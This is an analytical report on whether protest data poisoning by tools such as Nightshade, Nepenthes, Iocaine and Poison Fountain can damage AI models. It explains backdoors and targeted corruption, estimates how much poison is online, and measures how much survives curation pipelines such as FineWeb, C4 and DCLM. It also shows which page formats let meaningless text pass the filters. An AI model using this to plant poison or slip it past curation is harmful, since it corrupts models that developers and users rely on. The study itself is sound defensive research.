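# Whether mass protest poisoning of training data can damage frontier AI models

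## Protest poisoning and the kinds of damage it could do

Protest poisoning is the publishing of material meant to harm the AI models trained on it, to oppose either AI itself or the unlicensed scraping (automated copying) of web pages for training data. The material includes altered images, false text and broken code. Its makers mostly target frontier models, the most capable systems of the day. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes the simplest form of the plan, which is to feed future systems enough bad information to make them less useful.

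Writers disagree about whether poisoning training data counts as protest. SoylentNews' *In the face of rampant AI, is 'data poisoning' a new form of civil disobedience?*, a repost of an essay from The Conversation, places it in the tradition of workplace sabotage, alongside hotel workers who put salt in the sugar bowls. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, grants that people often manage to manipulate models but finds it hard to call the methods resistance. The effect of poisoned data on a model is a separate question that depends on how models learn.

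### How a model learns from the web

A language model processes text in tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than English words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes an enormous quantity of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then calculates a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions.

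Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. Suppose a page gives the Earth's mean radius as 7,381 kilometres instead of 6,371. Training on that page makes the wrong figure slightly more probable after similar words, just as training on a correct page does for the right figure. The choice of pages protects the model, as does the fact that most pages on the subject are correct.

Developers commonly scrape a wide range of sources because large models need so much training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens. Anyone who can publish on the scraped sources therefore has a possible way in, without needing an account with the developer or its permission. Many training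 sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026), a study of online opposition to AI and the tools it has produced, names three public sets that draw on the archive: FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline. Curation turns the crawled pages into a training set through extraction, filtering, deduplication and weighting.

Post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant or agent, uses smaller and more closely controlled data than pretraining. In the sequence that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the developer first trains the model on written examples of ideal answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from their choices to score new ones. Finally, the main model produces answers, and training favours those that score well. Vassilev and colleagues warn in the same taxonomy that poison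 can enter here too, because some developers collect instructions and ratings from large numbers of people. But someone who only runs a website is not normally one of those people. Protest poisoning acts on pretraining, and any effect it has there must survive post-training.

### The tools and what their makers want

Nightshade, the first of the main protest tools, came out in January 2024. It slightly changes an artwork's pixels so that an image generator trained on enough such works learns the wrong picture for a word. Artists use it, and Futurism describes such software as a way for them to ward off AIs that copy their work.

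A year later, in January 2025, two developers' tools appeared in response to a different grievance, the traffic from crawlers. Nepenthes and Iocaine are crawler tarpits, which feed crawlers endless generated pages, chiefly to waste their time and bandwidth. According to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, the maker of Nepenthes, who goes by Aaron, began planning it after Facebook's crawler hit his site more than 30 million times. He wanted to give "teeth" to robots.txt, the file in which a site owner lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone. Nepenthes generates its text with a Markov chain, a program that picks each word according to what tended to follow the preceding ones in a sample text, so short runs of words look plausible but the whole is meaningless. Iocaine stands in front of an ordinary website and returns generated pages to requests that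 match its rules for crawlers. Harm to models is secondary in this design, and Ars Technica treats the gibberish as a likely "bonus feature" for site owners who mainly object to the traffic.

Poison Fountain is a web service built to damage AI models. It generates new faulty code and text for every request, and website owners who support it forward crawlers' requests to it. Zhang and colleagues date its release to December 2025. The press found it in early January 2026, and Futurism reported on 12 January that it had launched the week before.

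*Poison Fountain*, a thread that atomic128 opened on the programmers' forum Hacker News, includes an example of the output. One commenter pasted in a short program about satellite orbits and challenged the others to find its errors at a glance. The program wrongly sets the Earth's radius at 7,381 kilometres. It also puts the satellite underground by subtracting its altitude from that radius, where the explanatory note above the line adds it. Anyone who ran the function at the stated altitude would notice at least one of the two faults, because the function takes the arcsine of a number greater than one and would return an error message. Other samples may well be subtler, and a language model doesn't run the code during pretraining anyway.

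The project's stated aim goes well beyond scraping. On its website, as quoted by Futurism, the project agrees with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that "machine intelligence is a threat to the human species" and continues: "In response to this threat we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." A member told The Register, the technology news site that first reported the project, that regulation could no longer stop a technology already spread worldwide, and that "what's left is weapons". The same source said that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies. Red Hot Cyber, also relying on The Register, reports that there are five of them but says only that some of them do. All of this rests on one unnamed source.

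Poison Fountain cites research as evidence that poisoning works. Red Hot Cyber traces the idea to work that the AI developer Anthropic published in October 2025, and SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* summarises that work as showing that a small amount of malicious data can significantly impair a model. The research found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant one particular behaviour in language models of several sizes. SoylentNews' essay overstates this finding, claiming that 250 documents could compromise the outputs of models of any size. A commenter in atomic128's thread pointed out on the day it was posted that the experiment taught a model to produce gibberish after one fixed string of characters, whereas Poison Fountain's text is different every time and has no specific, measurable objective. Whether the research supports the project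 depends on the kind of damage in question.

### Three kinds of damage

General degradation is a loss of quality across ordinary tasks, with no particular target. A chatbot degraded in this way writes clumsier letters than its predecessor, makes more arithmetic mistakes and produces code that fails more often. The TechRadar article describes this goal, and Poison Fountain's goal is most naturally read the same way. Vassilev and colleagues describe a precedent from 2008, when attackers targeted spam filters that learned from examples. They sent spam full of words common in legitimate mail, and the filters began to throw legitimate mail away.

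Targeted corruption plants an error about one concept, fact or preference. An assistant might be reliable on everything else but wrongly say that a certain museum is closed on Sundays, or recommend the same brand whenever someone asks about kettles. Nightshade is an example, since it targets the picture that an image generator associates with a single word.

The third kind, a backdoor, is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a particular word, string or situation. For example, a shop's customer-service bot could answer questions properly but print nonsense whenever a message contains a certain odd phrase. Researchers score a backdoor by its attack success rate, the fraction of triggered tests in which the planted behaviour appears. If 200 test messages contain the phrase and 190 of them produce nonsense, the rate is 95 per cent.

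Each kind of damage needs a different dose of poison, which can be stated as a count or a share. The poison count is the number of poisoned documents or images in the training set. The poisoned share is the fraction of the whole set that is poisoned, and it means little without a unit, because a set can have a small share of poisoned documents but a larger share of poisoned tokens if those documents are long. For example, 250 poisoned documents in a set of one billion are a poison count of 250 and a poisoned share of 0.000025 per cent of documents.

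The penalty described above gives a first idea of which measure counts when. Where the same context comes up again and again, the total penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 999 pages give the Earth's radius as 6,371 kilometres and one gives 7,381, training pushes the model towards about 99.9 per cent on the right figure. For a planted fact, then, the competition is the other material on that subject, and the opening hours of an obscure museum are a much softer target than the radius of the Earth. An invented trigger phrase has no competition at all, because the poisoned documents are the only evidence of what follows it. The model merely has to meet the phrase often enough to learn it, which is why a count can matter more than a share. General degradation is at the far end from this, since the poison has to outweigh good material in a very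 large number of ordinary contexts at once. (Real models carry lessons over from one context to another, so the arithmetic is only approximate.)

Published research also suggests that the amount of poison needed depends on the kind of damage. Vassilev and colleagues say that the simplest method of degrading a classifier, feeding it wrongly labelled examples, may require a large percentage of poisoned samples, while backdoors and targeted errors in generative models may require poisoning a relatively small portion of the data. Zhang and colleagues cite a result in which Nightshade corrupted one prompt in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL with fewer than 100 images. These figures come from attacks that researchers designed and controlled. Even so, they show that the question of whether protest poisoning can damage a model has three answers, and that evidence for one does not carry over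 to the others.

In the broad sense, model integrity means that a model behaves as its developer intended, without faults planted through its training data. All three kinds of damage reduce it. Poison Fountain's member used the word this way when telling The Register that poisoning attacks "compromise the cognitive integrity of the model". The NIST taxonomy defines an integrity violation more narrowly, as one that makes a system misperform in a way that serves the attacker's objective, which covers targeted corruption and backdoors. It puts indiscriminate degradation under availability, meaning users' timely and consistent access to a working system, on the reasoning that nobody can use a model that is bad at everything. Zhang and colleagues also separate the two goals. They put tarpits under availability, because tarpits keep crawlers occupied, and Poison Fountain under integrity. On NIST's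 definitions, much of Poison Fountain's output would fit better under availability, because it isn't designed to plant a specific error.

### Learning a falsehood and looking one up

Many chatbots and search engines now consult the web while they answer. The software puts the text of the pages it finds into the model's input next to the user's question, and the model writes its answer from both. This does not change the model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues therefore distinguish an attacker's control of training data from control of the documents or web pages that a system takes in when it is used.

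The best-known successes of the poisoning movement seem to have come through search results rather than training data. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that groups spreading misinformation once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Wilkowski's example is Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, which as late as February 2026 were describing a cat called Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath who wears a top hat and speaks Cantonese. Neither account traces how the falsehood got into the summary. But both products write summaries in response to searches, and the simplest explanation is that the search turned up a false page and the model repeated it. If so, "lobotomising" is the wrong word, because the model itself was not changed.

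If search is turned off and the question is asked again, an error that came from a retrieved page should disappear, while one learned in training should persist. A false page can affect live answers as soon as a search engine lists it, and stops affecting them when the engine drops it. A page that reaches pretraining can affect only models trained afterwards, but its effect stays in their parameters after the page is gone. A joke that fools a search summary therefore tells us very little about whether protesters can damage a model.

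### From a published page to a damaged model

A protest can work through training only if somebody makes the material and puts it where a crawler can reach it, a crawler stores it, and curation keeps it. Zhang and colleagues point out that the operator of a tool controls only what its web address serves, while whoever builds the training set controls crawling, extraction, filtering, deduplication and admission. If protesters publish *M* pages, crawlers store a fraction *c* of them and curation keeps a fraction *k* of those, the training set contains *M* × *c* × *k* poisoned documents. With invented but not absurd values of a million pages, 1 per cent and a tenth, that comes to 1,000 documents. The number of pages a tool has generated is therefore a poor guide to how many reach the training set.

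The surviving documents must then be numerous and consistent enough to shift the model's predictions, and the effect must last through the rest of pretraining and through post-training. The damage must also go unnoticed by the developer, who could otherwise remove the data and train again, or hold the model back. This last condition is the hardest for general degradation to meet because, as Vassilev and colleagues note, such poisoning usually shows up in standard performance measures. A backdoor is much more likely to go unnoticed, because ordinary tests do not contain the trigger. But protesters who want the public to watch a model fail would have to publish the trigger, which would also reveal it to the developer.

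## How much poison protesters put on the web

People often confuse four quantities when they discuss how much poison is on the web. Interest is the number of people who approve of a tool or would like to use it. Downloads are copies of the tool. Deployments are websites that serve poisoned pages to crawlers and artists who post altered images. Published items are the poisoned pages and altered images, and only these can end up in a training set.

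The figures shrink quickly along the way, at least for text. They are also easy to misread, as shown by a survey about Glaze, a tool from the same University of Chicago team as Nightshade. Glaze alters a picture so that a model detects a different artistic style, which is meant to stop people from training an image generator to imitate the artist. In the survey, reported in the paper that introduced the tool, *Glaze* (2023), more than 88 per cent of 1,156 artists said they would like to use it. That figure measures interest in the tool, not how many altered pictures artists put online.

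### What Reddit users discuss and what they deploy

The best evidence on protesters' behaviour comes from Zhang and colleagues, who collected 931,640 posts written between November 2022 and June 2026 in 25 Reddit communities. Twenty-one of the communities exist to oppose, defend or argue about AI, and the other four are large general forums such as r/ChatGPT. The researchers searched the posts for 62 words and phrases connected with 46 known tools and actions, and found 23,913 candidates. They then used a language model to identify 3,312 posts that described an action against AI. On a sample of 378 candidates, the model's classifications agreed closely with those of human coders (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

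A post counted as an "action" if its author just asked how to use a tool or discussed one in some detail. Even under this broad definition, only 151 of the 3,312 posts (4.6 per cent) concerned data poisoning, and 59 of those came from a single forum devoted to Poison Fountain. In the general forums, more than half of the actions were about detecting AI-written text.

The 4.6 per cent leaves out most posts about Nightshade. Because Nightshade works by changing pixels, Zhang and colleagues count most of these posts under image cloaking, a separate category for altering pictures to mislead models. Nightshade came up in 465 of the action posts and Poison Fountain in 64. Adding every Nightshade post to the 151 would bring poisoning to at most 19 per cent of actions. Adding the whole cloaking category would overcount poisoning, since nearly as many posts mention Glaze, which defends an artist's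 style and isn't designed to damage a model for other users.

The keyword search also missed many posts. When the researchers checked 2,000 random posts it had missed, they found 31 that described an action, which suggests roughly 14,000 across the whole collection. They estimate that the search caught nearly every post about image cloaking and tarpits but only 9 per cent of those about opting out of training. It would probably have missed someone who fills a blog with false facts and tells Reddit about it without naming a tool or using a stock phrase such as "data poisoning". It would probably also have missed anyone who organises on Discord or keeps quiet.

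To count deployments, the researchers examined 465 whole threads, including comments, that mentioned at least one of nine tools. In 57 of them, somebody claimed to have deployed one. These can't be counted as 57 sources of poison, because the nine tools include robots.txt, which poisons nothing, and Glaze. Based on the study's percentages, about 25 of the 57 threads mentioned Nightshade, 12 mentioned Poison Fountain and nine mentioned robots.txt, with some threads mentioning more than one tool. The researchers also looked for web addresses and narrowed 173 candidates to eight that community members had described as publicly serving generated content. One of the eight served ordinary blog pages instead.

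Eight is surely too low for the whole web, because the search covered only Reddit and protesters have good reason not to advertise their traps. But far more website owners block crawlers than poison them. Zhang and colleagues report that by July 2025 more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects web traffic, had chosen to block AI crawlers. A website can't feed poisoned data to a crawler it blocks, so owners have to choose between the two.

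Serving poisoned text also requires some control over a web server, which many artists lack. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59 per cent had never heard of robots.txt, a much simpler measure. The artists who use Nightshade and the site owners who run tarpits are probably mostly different people.

Kudurru, a network of websites, was much larger than anything the Reddit study found. The start-up Spawning built it to detect attempts to harvest images in bulk. A website's owner can then either block the scraper or send it pictures that don't match what it requested. Before Nightshade came out, TRT World carried an agency report that more than a thousand websites had joined. The report doesn't include how many chose each option, so the number that sent false pictures could be anywhere from almost none to nearly all.

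### One service behind many websites

The developer of Poison Fountain opened a forum for it, r/PoisonFountain, in February 2026 and used it to announce the service and post settings for common web servers. By mid-June the forum had 306 threads. Zhang and colleagues found that the developer had written 53.6 per cent of the 291 posts with a known author and 22.9 per cent of the 3,182 comments. The other known authors together wrote about 135 posts in four and a half months, a small number for a mass movement.

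Claims that the poison works appear in 39.5 per cent of r/PoisonFountain threads, and scepticism appears in 16.3 per cent. Neither figure shows whether the poison damages models. In the wider study, 77 per cent of threads that mention Nightshade contain sceptical remarks, even though that tool has published experiments behind it. The lower rate of scepticism in r/PoisonFountain more likely reflects who reads a developer's own forum than how well the poison works.

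The volume of poison, though, depends less on the number of supporters than on the number of requests from crawlers, because each request produces a new document. When the researchers sent the service 2,000 requests in August 2026, 98 per cent of the responses were unique. Ten websites that crawlers visit constantly could therefore publish more poison than a thousand that they rarely visit. Improvements to the generator also take effect on every participating website without any work by the owners. The developer announced 11 new versions between February and June.

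If the developer loses interest or can no longer pay for the server, every participating website would stop supplying poison at the same time, although documents that crawlers have already stored would remain. The variety of tools gives little protection against this. Miasma, for example, has its own following on Reddit but only forwards crawlers' requests to Poison Fountain.

When Poison Fountain launched, Futurism reported that its website advertised "a practically endless stream of poisoned training data". This describes what the server could produce, since it creates each document only when a crawler requests it. Tarpits such as Iocaine also create pages on request. When Zhang and colleagues sent a crawler into their own copy of Iocaine, each request revealed 4.37 new addresses on average, and the crawler still had 5,053 addresses waiting when they stopped it after 1,500 requests. Because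 these sites have no fixed number of pages, the amount of poison they put on the web is best measured by the pages they have served. The operators could count these from their own records, but nobody has published a total across all operators.

### Downloads of Nightshade and Glaze

For images, the most quoted figures are download counts. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the five days after its release in January 2024, according to VentureBeat, so many that its makers had to offer copies from other servers. Glaze had been downloaded 2.2 million times by then. Ben Zhao, the computer scientist behind both tools, later said that Glaze had reached five million downloads in 21 months, which would be around December 2024. University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* puts the latest Glaze count at almost seven million.

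The makers do not seem to have published a later figure for Nightshade alone. *Light in the darkness* (2025), TU Darmstadt's announcement of research on ways around both tools, gives a combined total of more than 8.8 million by June 2025. Glaze had about five million by then, so Nightshade can't have had much more than 3.8 million. If Glaze was close to seven million, Nightshade had about two million.

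None of this shows how many altered images are online, and the makers don't know either. The Glaze Project, the team's public name, says Glaze runs on the artist's own computer and sends back no pictures or data, apart from checking for updates. Downloads can also outnumber users, because one person may download several versions. The Glaze Project's *Download Nightshade* (2024) announced a new version for Mac users in April 2024, less than three months after the first, and anyone who wanted it had to download the program again. Glaze has also had several versions.

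Some people who download a tool never use it on work they publish. Many artists' computers were too weak to run Glaze, and in August 2023 the team opened WebGlaze, which does the processing on rented servers. WebGlaze requires an invitation and an account, so the team can count its users. Chicago Innovation's *UChicago SAND Lab*, a profile written when Glaze had 1.3 million downloads, says that "thousands of artists" used WebGlaze. The two figures describe different services, so their ratio is not a rate of use. Other downloaders had no intention of protesting. Zhang and colleagues found a post in a pro-AI community with a dataset and training settings for measuring Nightshade's effects.

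Other evidence suggests that use is common, at least among artists who worry about AI. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, 71 per cent of a subgroup of 169 artists used Glaze. Two members of the survey team helped to make Glaze, and artists who answer questions about AI scraping are likely to be more worried about it than most. The result also covers Glaze rather than Nightshade, which can take more effort to use because its makers advise artists whose style might be copied to run both programs on every picture they post.

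Few people have tried to estimate the number of poisoned images. Stealth Cloud, an anonymous website, puts it at 100 million by the end of 2024. The site also says Nightshade was downloaded over a million times within 72 hours, which is four times the number its makers reported for five days. It doesn't explain how it got either figure, so it would be unwise to rely on its estimate.

### Low, middle and high estimates

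There is no reliable count, so the table below uses scenarios with stated assumptions. The number of pages is the number of websites multiplied by the number of pages each one serves to crawlers in a year. The number of images is Nightshade's downloads multiplied by the share that lead to an active user and by the number of altered images each active user posts.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
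| Websites serving poison or tarpit text | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Pages served per website per year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Total pages per year | 10,000 | 10 million | 10 billion |
| Nightshade downloads | 250,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Share leading to an active user | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| Altered images posted per user | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Total images since 2024 | 25,000 | 2 million | 100 million |

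The low estimate of the number of websites is the eight addresses from Reddit, rounded up. The middle estimate is the size of the Kudurru network, which implies more than a hundred unannounced websites for each one that Reddit users disclosed. The high estimate would require about a tenth of the Cloudflare customers who block AI crawlers to start feeding the crawlers poison instead.

Common Crawl captured 511 pages from one Nepenthes tarpit in the first half of 2026, which is close to the low rate of 1,000 pages a year. Ten crawlers at that rate would give the middle rate of 10,000, and the high rate of 100,000 is ten times larger again. A single website can far exceed even the high rate. Facebook's crawler, for example, made over 30 million requests to the Nepenthes developer's site. But it would be odd to assume such traffic for 100,000 websites, most of them presumably small.

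For images, the download figures come from the makers' counts and the subtraction above, while the shares of active users and the images per user are guesses. The high scenario happens to reach Stealth Cloud's figure of 100 million, but it assumes that a million people each post a hundred altered pictures. The middle scenario assumes that 100,000 people each post 20, which is more plausible for a tool with about two million downloads.

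The documented evidence on the number of pages is much closer to the low scenario than to the middle one. The high scenario is a useful ceiling because an argument that protest poisoning can't degrade a model is more convincing if it still holds at ten billion pages.

These totals cover what protesters offer to all crawlers combined, and any one developer or archive collects only part of it. They exclude images treated with Glaze alone, which would raise the middle figure for images to about nine million if counted at the same rates of use. They also exclude falsehoods written by hand and Slopinator, a program that packages Poison Fountain's faulty code and uploads it to GitHub. Only two of the action posts on Reddit mention Slopinator.

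The page totals also indicate the load on a shared service. If Poison Fountain supplied every page in the middle scenario, its server would have to generate one document about every three seconds. In the high scenario, it would have to generate more than 300 a second all year, unless tarpits, which generate their own text, supplied many of the pages.

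## What crawling and filtering remove before training

At least one page of protest text has ended up in a public training set. Common Crawl saved the page from a Nepenthes tarpit in early 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later found it in FineWeb, a dataset for training language models. A Markov chain generated the text, which is meaningless. In one sentence, "the Red Sox against the Dutch" was "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas".

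Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, made FineWeb. The company published its code and trained small models to test each stage of curation, so its account shows what a page like this one has to pass.

### One page through a public pipeline

In the first step, Common Crawl's crawler requests an address and stores whatever the server sends back, even if the page is nonsense. Crawling at this scale takes a lot of money and expertise, but *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own crawlers.

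FineWeb next drops pages whose addresses are on a blocklist of adult sites. This step ignores the text of the page and removes few pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a language model with openly documented training data, reports a loss of roughly 1 per cent from blocklists of this kind.

Next, a program called Trafilatura extracts the main text from the page's HTML and discards menus and other clutter. The choice of extractor measurably affects the finished model. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) trained otherwise identical models on the output of different extractors and scored them on 22 tasks, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for a perfect result. The model trained on Trafilatura's text scored 24.5, while the one trained on the plain-text version that Common Crawl supplies scored 20.7. Because Trafilatura judges layout and Nepenthes pages contain paragraphs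 of prose, it keeps most of their text.

A classifier then estimates each page's language. FineWeb keeps a page if its score for English is at least 0.65. *FineWeb2* (2025), the paper on FineWeb's multilingual successor, reports that about 40 per cent of Common Crawl documents reach that threshold. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which describes an earlier dataset with the same threshold, says that a page with a low score for every language usually contains no natural text. The Nepenthes page scored 0.985. The classifier measures only how closely a text resembles English, so text generated by a Markov chain trained on English passes easily.

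Rule-based quality checks remove far more. In the *Olmo 3* pipeline, they discarded 76 per cent of all documents before the language check. FineWeb first applies rules that DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model. These rules count words, check that most words contain a letter, look for common words such as "the" and measure repetition. FineWeb also uses rules from C4, an older dataset, to discard very short pages and pages that contain a curly bracket or the dummy text "lorem ipsum".

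Hugging Face then added three rules of its own. A page fails if 12 per cent or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10 per cent of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67 per cent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. To find these rules, Penedo and colleagues compared a better and a worse version of the same crawl on more than 50 statistics. They drew up 16 candidate rules, trained models on the filtered text and kept the three rules that raised benchmark scores the most. The rules therefore select text that helps a small model do well on tests, whether or not the text is accurate. Most Nepenthes pages pass the Gopher rules but fail Hugging Face's own, though the Red Sox page passed both.

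Deduplication removes pages that closely resemble others. FineWeb uses a method called MinHash, which splits each page into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 numbers from them. The probability that two pages match on any one number is *s*, the fraction of their distinct runs that appear in both. The numbers form 14 groups of eight, and two pages count as duplicates if they match on all eight numbers in at least one group. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is about 5 per cent when *s* is one half, 77 per cent when it is three quarters and over 99.9 per cent when it is nine tenths. FineWeb keeps one page from each cluster of duplicates.

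Deduplication rarely removes freshly generated nonsense, because such text seldom resembles other pages closely enough. It can even raise the proportion of junk. When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated 96 crawls together, only a tenth of one 2013 crawl remained, and that tenth was worse than the text they had removed, with more adverts and incoherent lists of keywords. A likely reason is that useful pages reappear in later crawls or on other sites, while junk often appears only once. The team settled on deduplicating each crawl separately.

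FineWeb's filtering ends there, but stricter datasets add a learned quality classifier. Li and colleagues trained the one for DCLM-baseline on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text, taken from a collection of instructions with answers and from popular posts in a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The other half were random web pages. The classifier scores each new page by its resemblance to the good examples, and DCLM-baseline keeps the top 10 per cent. FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, selects pages for educational value. The language model Llama 3 rated 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, and a smaller model learned to imitate the ratings. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that score at least 3, which contain about 9 per cent of FineWeb's tokens.

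The last step is source weighting, in which the developer decides how often each collection is used in training. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a training mix that divides crawled text into quality tiers and gives more weight to better sources. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a mix that uses one collection's high-quality crawl text three times and omits its medium-quality text. These decisions apply to whole tiers, so a poisoned page that gets into that collection's high-quality tier is also used three times.

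None of these steps tests whether a page is true. They don't compare its claims with a reference work or run its code to see if it works. A page that gives the Earth's radius as 7,381 kilometres passes or fails just as it would with the correct figure.

### What Common Crawl stored from the protest tools

A crawler has to store a page before this filtering matters. Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl's index for the eight addresses that Reddit users had disclosed, downloaded every archived page and counted only those that contained a tool's output. The six monthly crawls from January to June 2026 had made 704 captures from three of the addresses. Removing repeats left 564 distinct documents.

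Only 14 of the 564 documents came from Poison Fountain. The Nepenthes tarpit supplied 495, from 511 captures. The remaining 55 came from a tarpit that a blogger had built for their own website. It accounted for 179 captures but served a small number of pages under many addresses, with one page appearing under 13.

The other five addresses yielded no poisoned text. One blocks AI crawlers. Another builds its text in the visitor's browser, so Common Crawl stored the page without it. A third returned only a "too many requests" error, and a fourth served ordinary blog posts. The fifth, an independent deployment of Poison Fountain, doesn't appear in Common Crawl.

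All three addresses that yielded anything belong to the tools' developers, so the study found no captured poison from an ordinary supporter's website. The sample is small, but the obstacles are mundane and other protesters will probably meet them too.

The largest source was a pair of websites run by Iocaine's developer, which nobody had mentioned on Reddit. They account for 4,353 distinct documents in Common Crawl, or 88.5 per cent of all the tool output that Zhang and colleagues found there. The researchers exclude these documents from their count of 564 because they did not come from disclosed addresses.

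The count for Poison Fountain is a minimum, because a website that forwards crawlers to the service serves the poison under its own address, and someone looking through the index would have no reason to suspect it. Searching for the text doesn't work either. The researchers extracted distinctive strings from 2,000 Poison Fountain documents, and each confirmed error occurred exactly once. The strings that recurred were genuine names and boilerplate from the source material. The researchers also tried to detect invented names in code by checking names against a list of real ones, but this wrongly flagged 61.5 per cent of genuine names.

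Common Crawl's data also can't show what AI companies' own crawlers collect, and the companies don't publish what those crawlers fetch or store. Those crawlers may well have collected much more.

### How much of the output survives filtering

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt four public pipelines to see how curation affects the tools' output. Three are for text, and the fourth comes from StarCoder2, an openly documented family of models for writing code. The researchers collected fresh output from Poison Fountain and generated tarpit pages themselves. They ran both through the pipelines, along with real material for comparison. The table gives the share of documents that survived each pipeline.

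| | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM | StarCoder2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% | – |
| Nepenthes pages | 5.6–6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% | – |
| Iocaine pages | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% | – |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% | – |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% | – |
| Poison Fountain code | – | – | – | 93.6% |
| Unfiltered GitHub code | – | – | – | 95.0% |

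Poison Fountain's code gets through filtering almost as well as real code from GitHub, the main public site for sharing code. StarCoder2's pipeline removes near-duplicates, automatically generated files and files with an odd layout, such as very long lines. Little of Poison Fountain's code meets these criteria. The code is syntactically valid 99.7 per cent of the time, and 3 per cent of its documents refer to missing software libraries, compared with 10 per cent of the real code documents in a standard collection.

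Much of the code is nevertheless wrong. Three researchers read 164 samples and found defects in 66.5 per cent of them, such as broken logic or the misuse of a real programming interface. In one sample, a program checks whether a value exists and then does the opposite of what it should in each case. Among the samples that StarCoder2's filters kept, 65.2 per cent were defective, so filtering barely changed the defect rate. The researchers found no defects in about a third of the samples, which would presumably act as ordinary training data.

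The 93.6 per cent figure applies only to code uploaded to public repositories. StarCoder2 takes its code from repositories, whereas Poison Fountain serves its output through websites. Slopinator was built to get poisoned code into repositories, but there is no sign that many people use it. All ten Poison Fountain code documents stored by Common Crawl passed StarCoder2's filters when the researchers tested them, but a pipeline that reads only repositories would not have collected them.

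FineWeb removes Poison Fountain's text more often than ordinary English web pages, and C4 removes it slightly less often. Of the web pages that passed the language check, 33.2 per cent passed the rest of FineWeb's filters and 46.8 per cent passed the rest of C4's. Poison Fountain's text passes both sets of filters more often than unfiltered web pages as a whole, but that comparison is less fair because only 28.1 per cent of those pages were in English, and most of the others failed for that reason alone.

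The Gopher rule that most words must contain a letter accounts for 97.2 per cent of FineWeb's removals of Poison Fountain's text. FineWeb does not remove the text for being false. Most of it imitates technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols, and real documentation fails the same rule. FineWeb kept 1.6 per cent of the imitation documentation and 0.3 per cent of the real documentation.

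Since 13 per cent of Poison Fountain's text survived overall, the text that doesn't look like documentation must survive much more often. Zhang and colleagues classified 50 samples and found that 41 were documentation and seven were written as news. If those proportions hold generally, roughly two thirds of the text that isn't documentation gets through FineWeb. The text that gets through is no more accurate than the rest. Of the 27 text samples that the researchers had read and that passed FineWeb, 23 contained a defect.

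DCLM removes nearly everything, so its result of 0.1 per cent overstates how well it defends against poison. It kept only 1.2 per cent even of the text that FineWeb had already accepted. Applied on its own, without the earlier rules, DCLM's learned classifier scored 42.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's text above the threshold, compared with 11.2 per cent of real English pages. It also approved 89.7 per cent of Iocaine's output, which consists of titles, metadata and links with no article underneath. DCLM's low result is therefore not evidence that the classifier detects poison, because the cruder rules before it removed most of the poison.

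Some pipelines discard pages whose perplexity is too high. Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average penalty per token, so it is low for predictable text. This filter would also favour Poison Fountain's text, which had a median perplexity of 31, against 42 for FineWeb's.

### Why page format matters so much

The blogger's tarpit produces text as meaningless as that of Nepenthes, but 69.1 per cent of its pages passed FineWeb's filters and 63.6 per cent passed C4's. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt its page layout, filled it with their own Markov text and changed one feature at a time. FineWeb's filters kept 91.9 per cent of the rebuilt pages. That figure fell to 16.4 per cent without full stops at the ends of paragraphs and to 0.3 per cent with shorter paragraphs, although the text was equally meaningless in every version.

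The pipelines removed pages for different reasons. Increasing the number of links from five to 60 made no difference under FineWeb, because its extractor discards a list of links as navigation. Under C4, which renders the full page, the share of pages that survived fell from 49.2 to 28.6 per cent. C4's list of forbidden words had already lowered the original rate. The Markov generator was trained on Victorian scientific prose, and C4 rejected about half of the pages because they mentioned sexual selection. DCLM's classifier rejected all of the pages.

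FineWeb removes almost all Iocaine pages at the extraction step, where Trafilatura found no main text in 1,999 of 2,000 pages. Common Crawl contains 4,353 Iocaine documents, but on these figures FineWeb would keep none of them and C4 would keep about 165.

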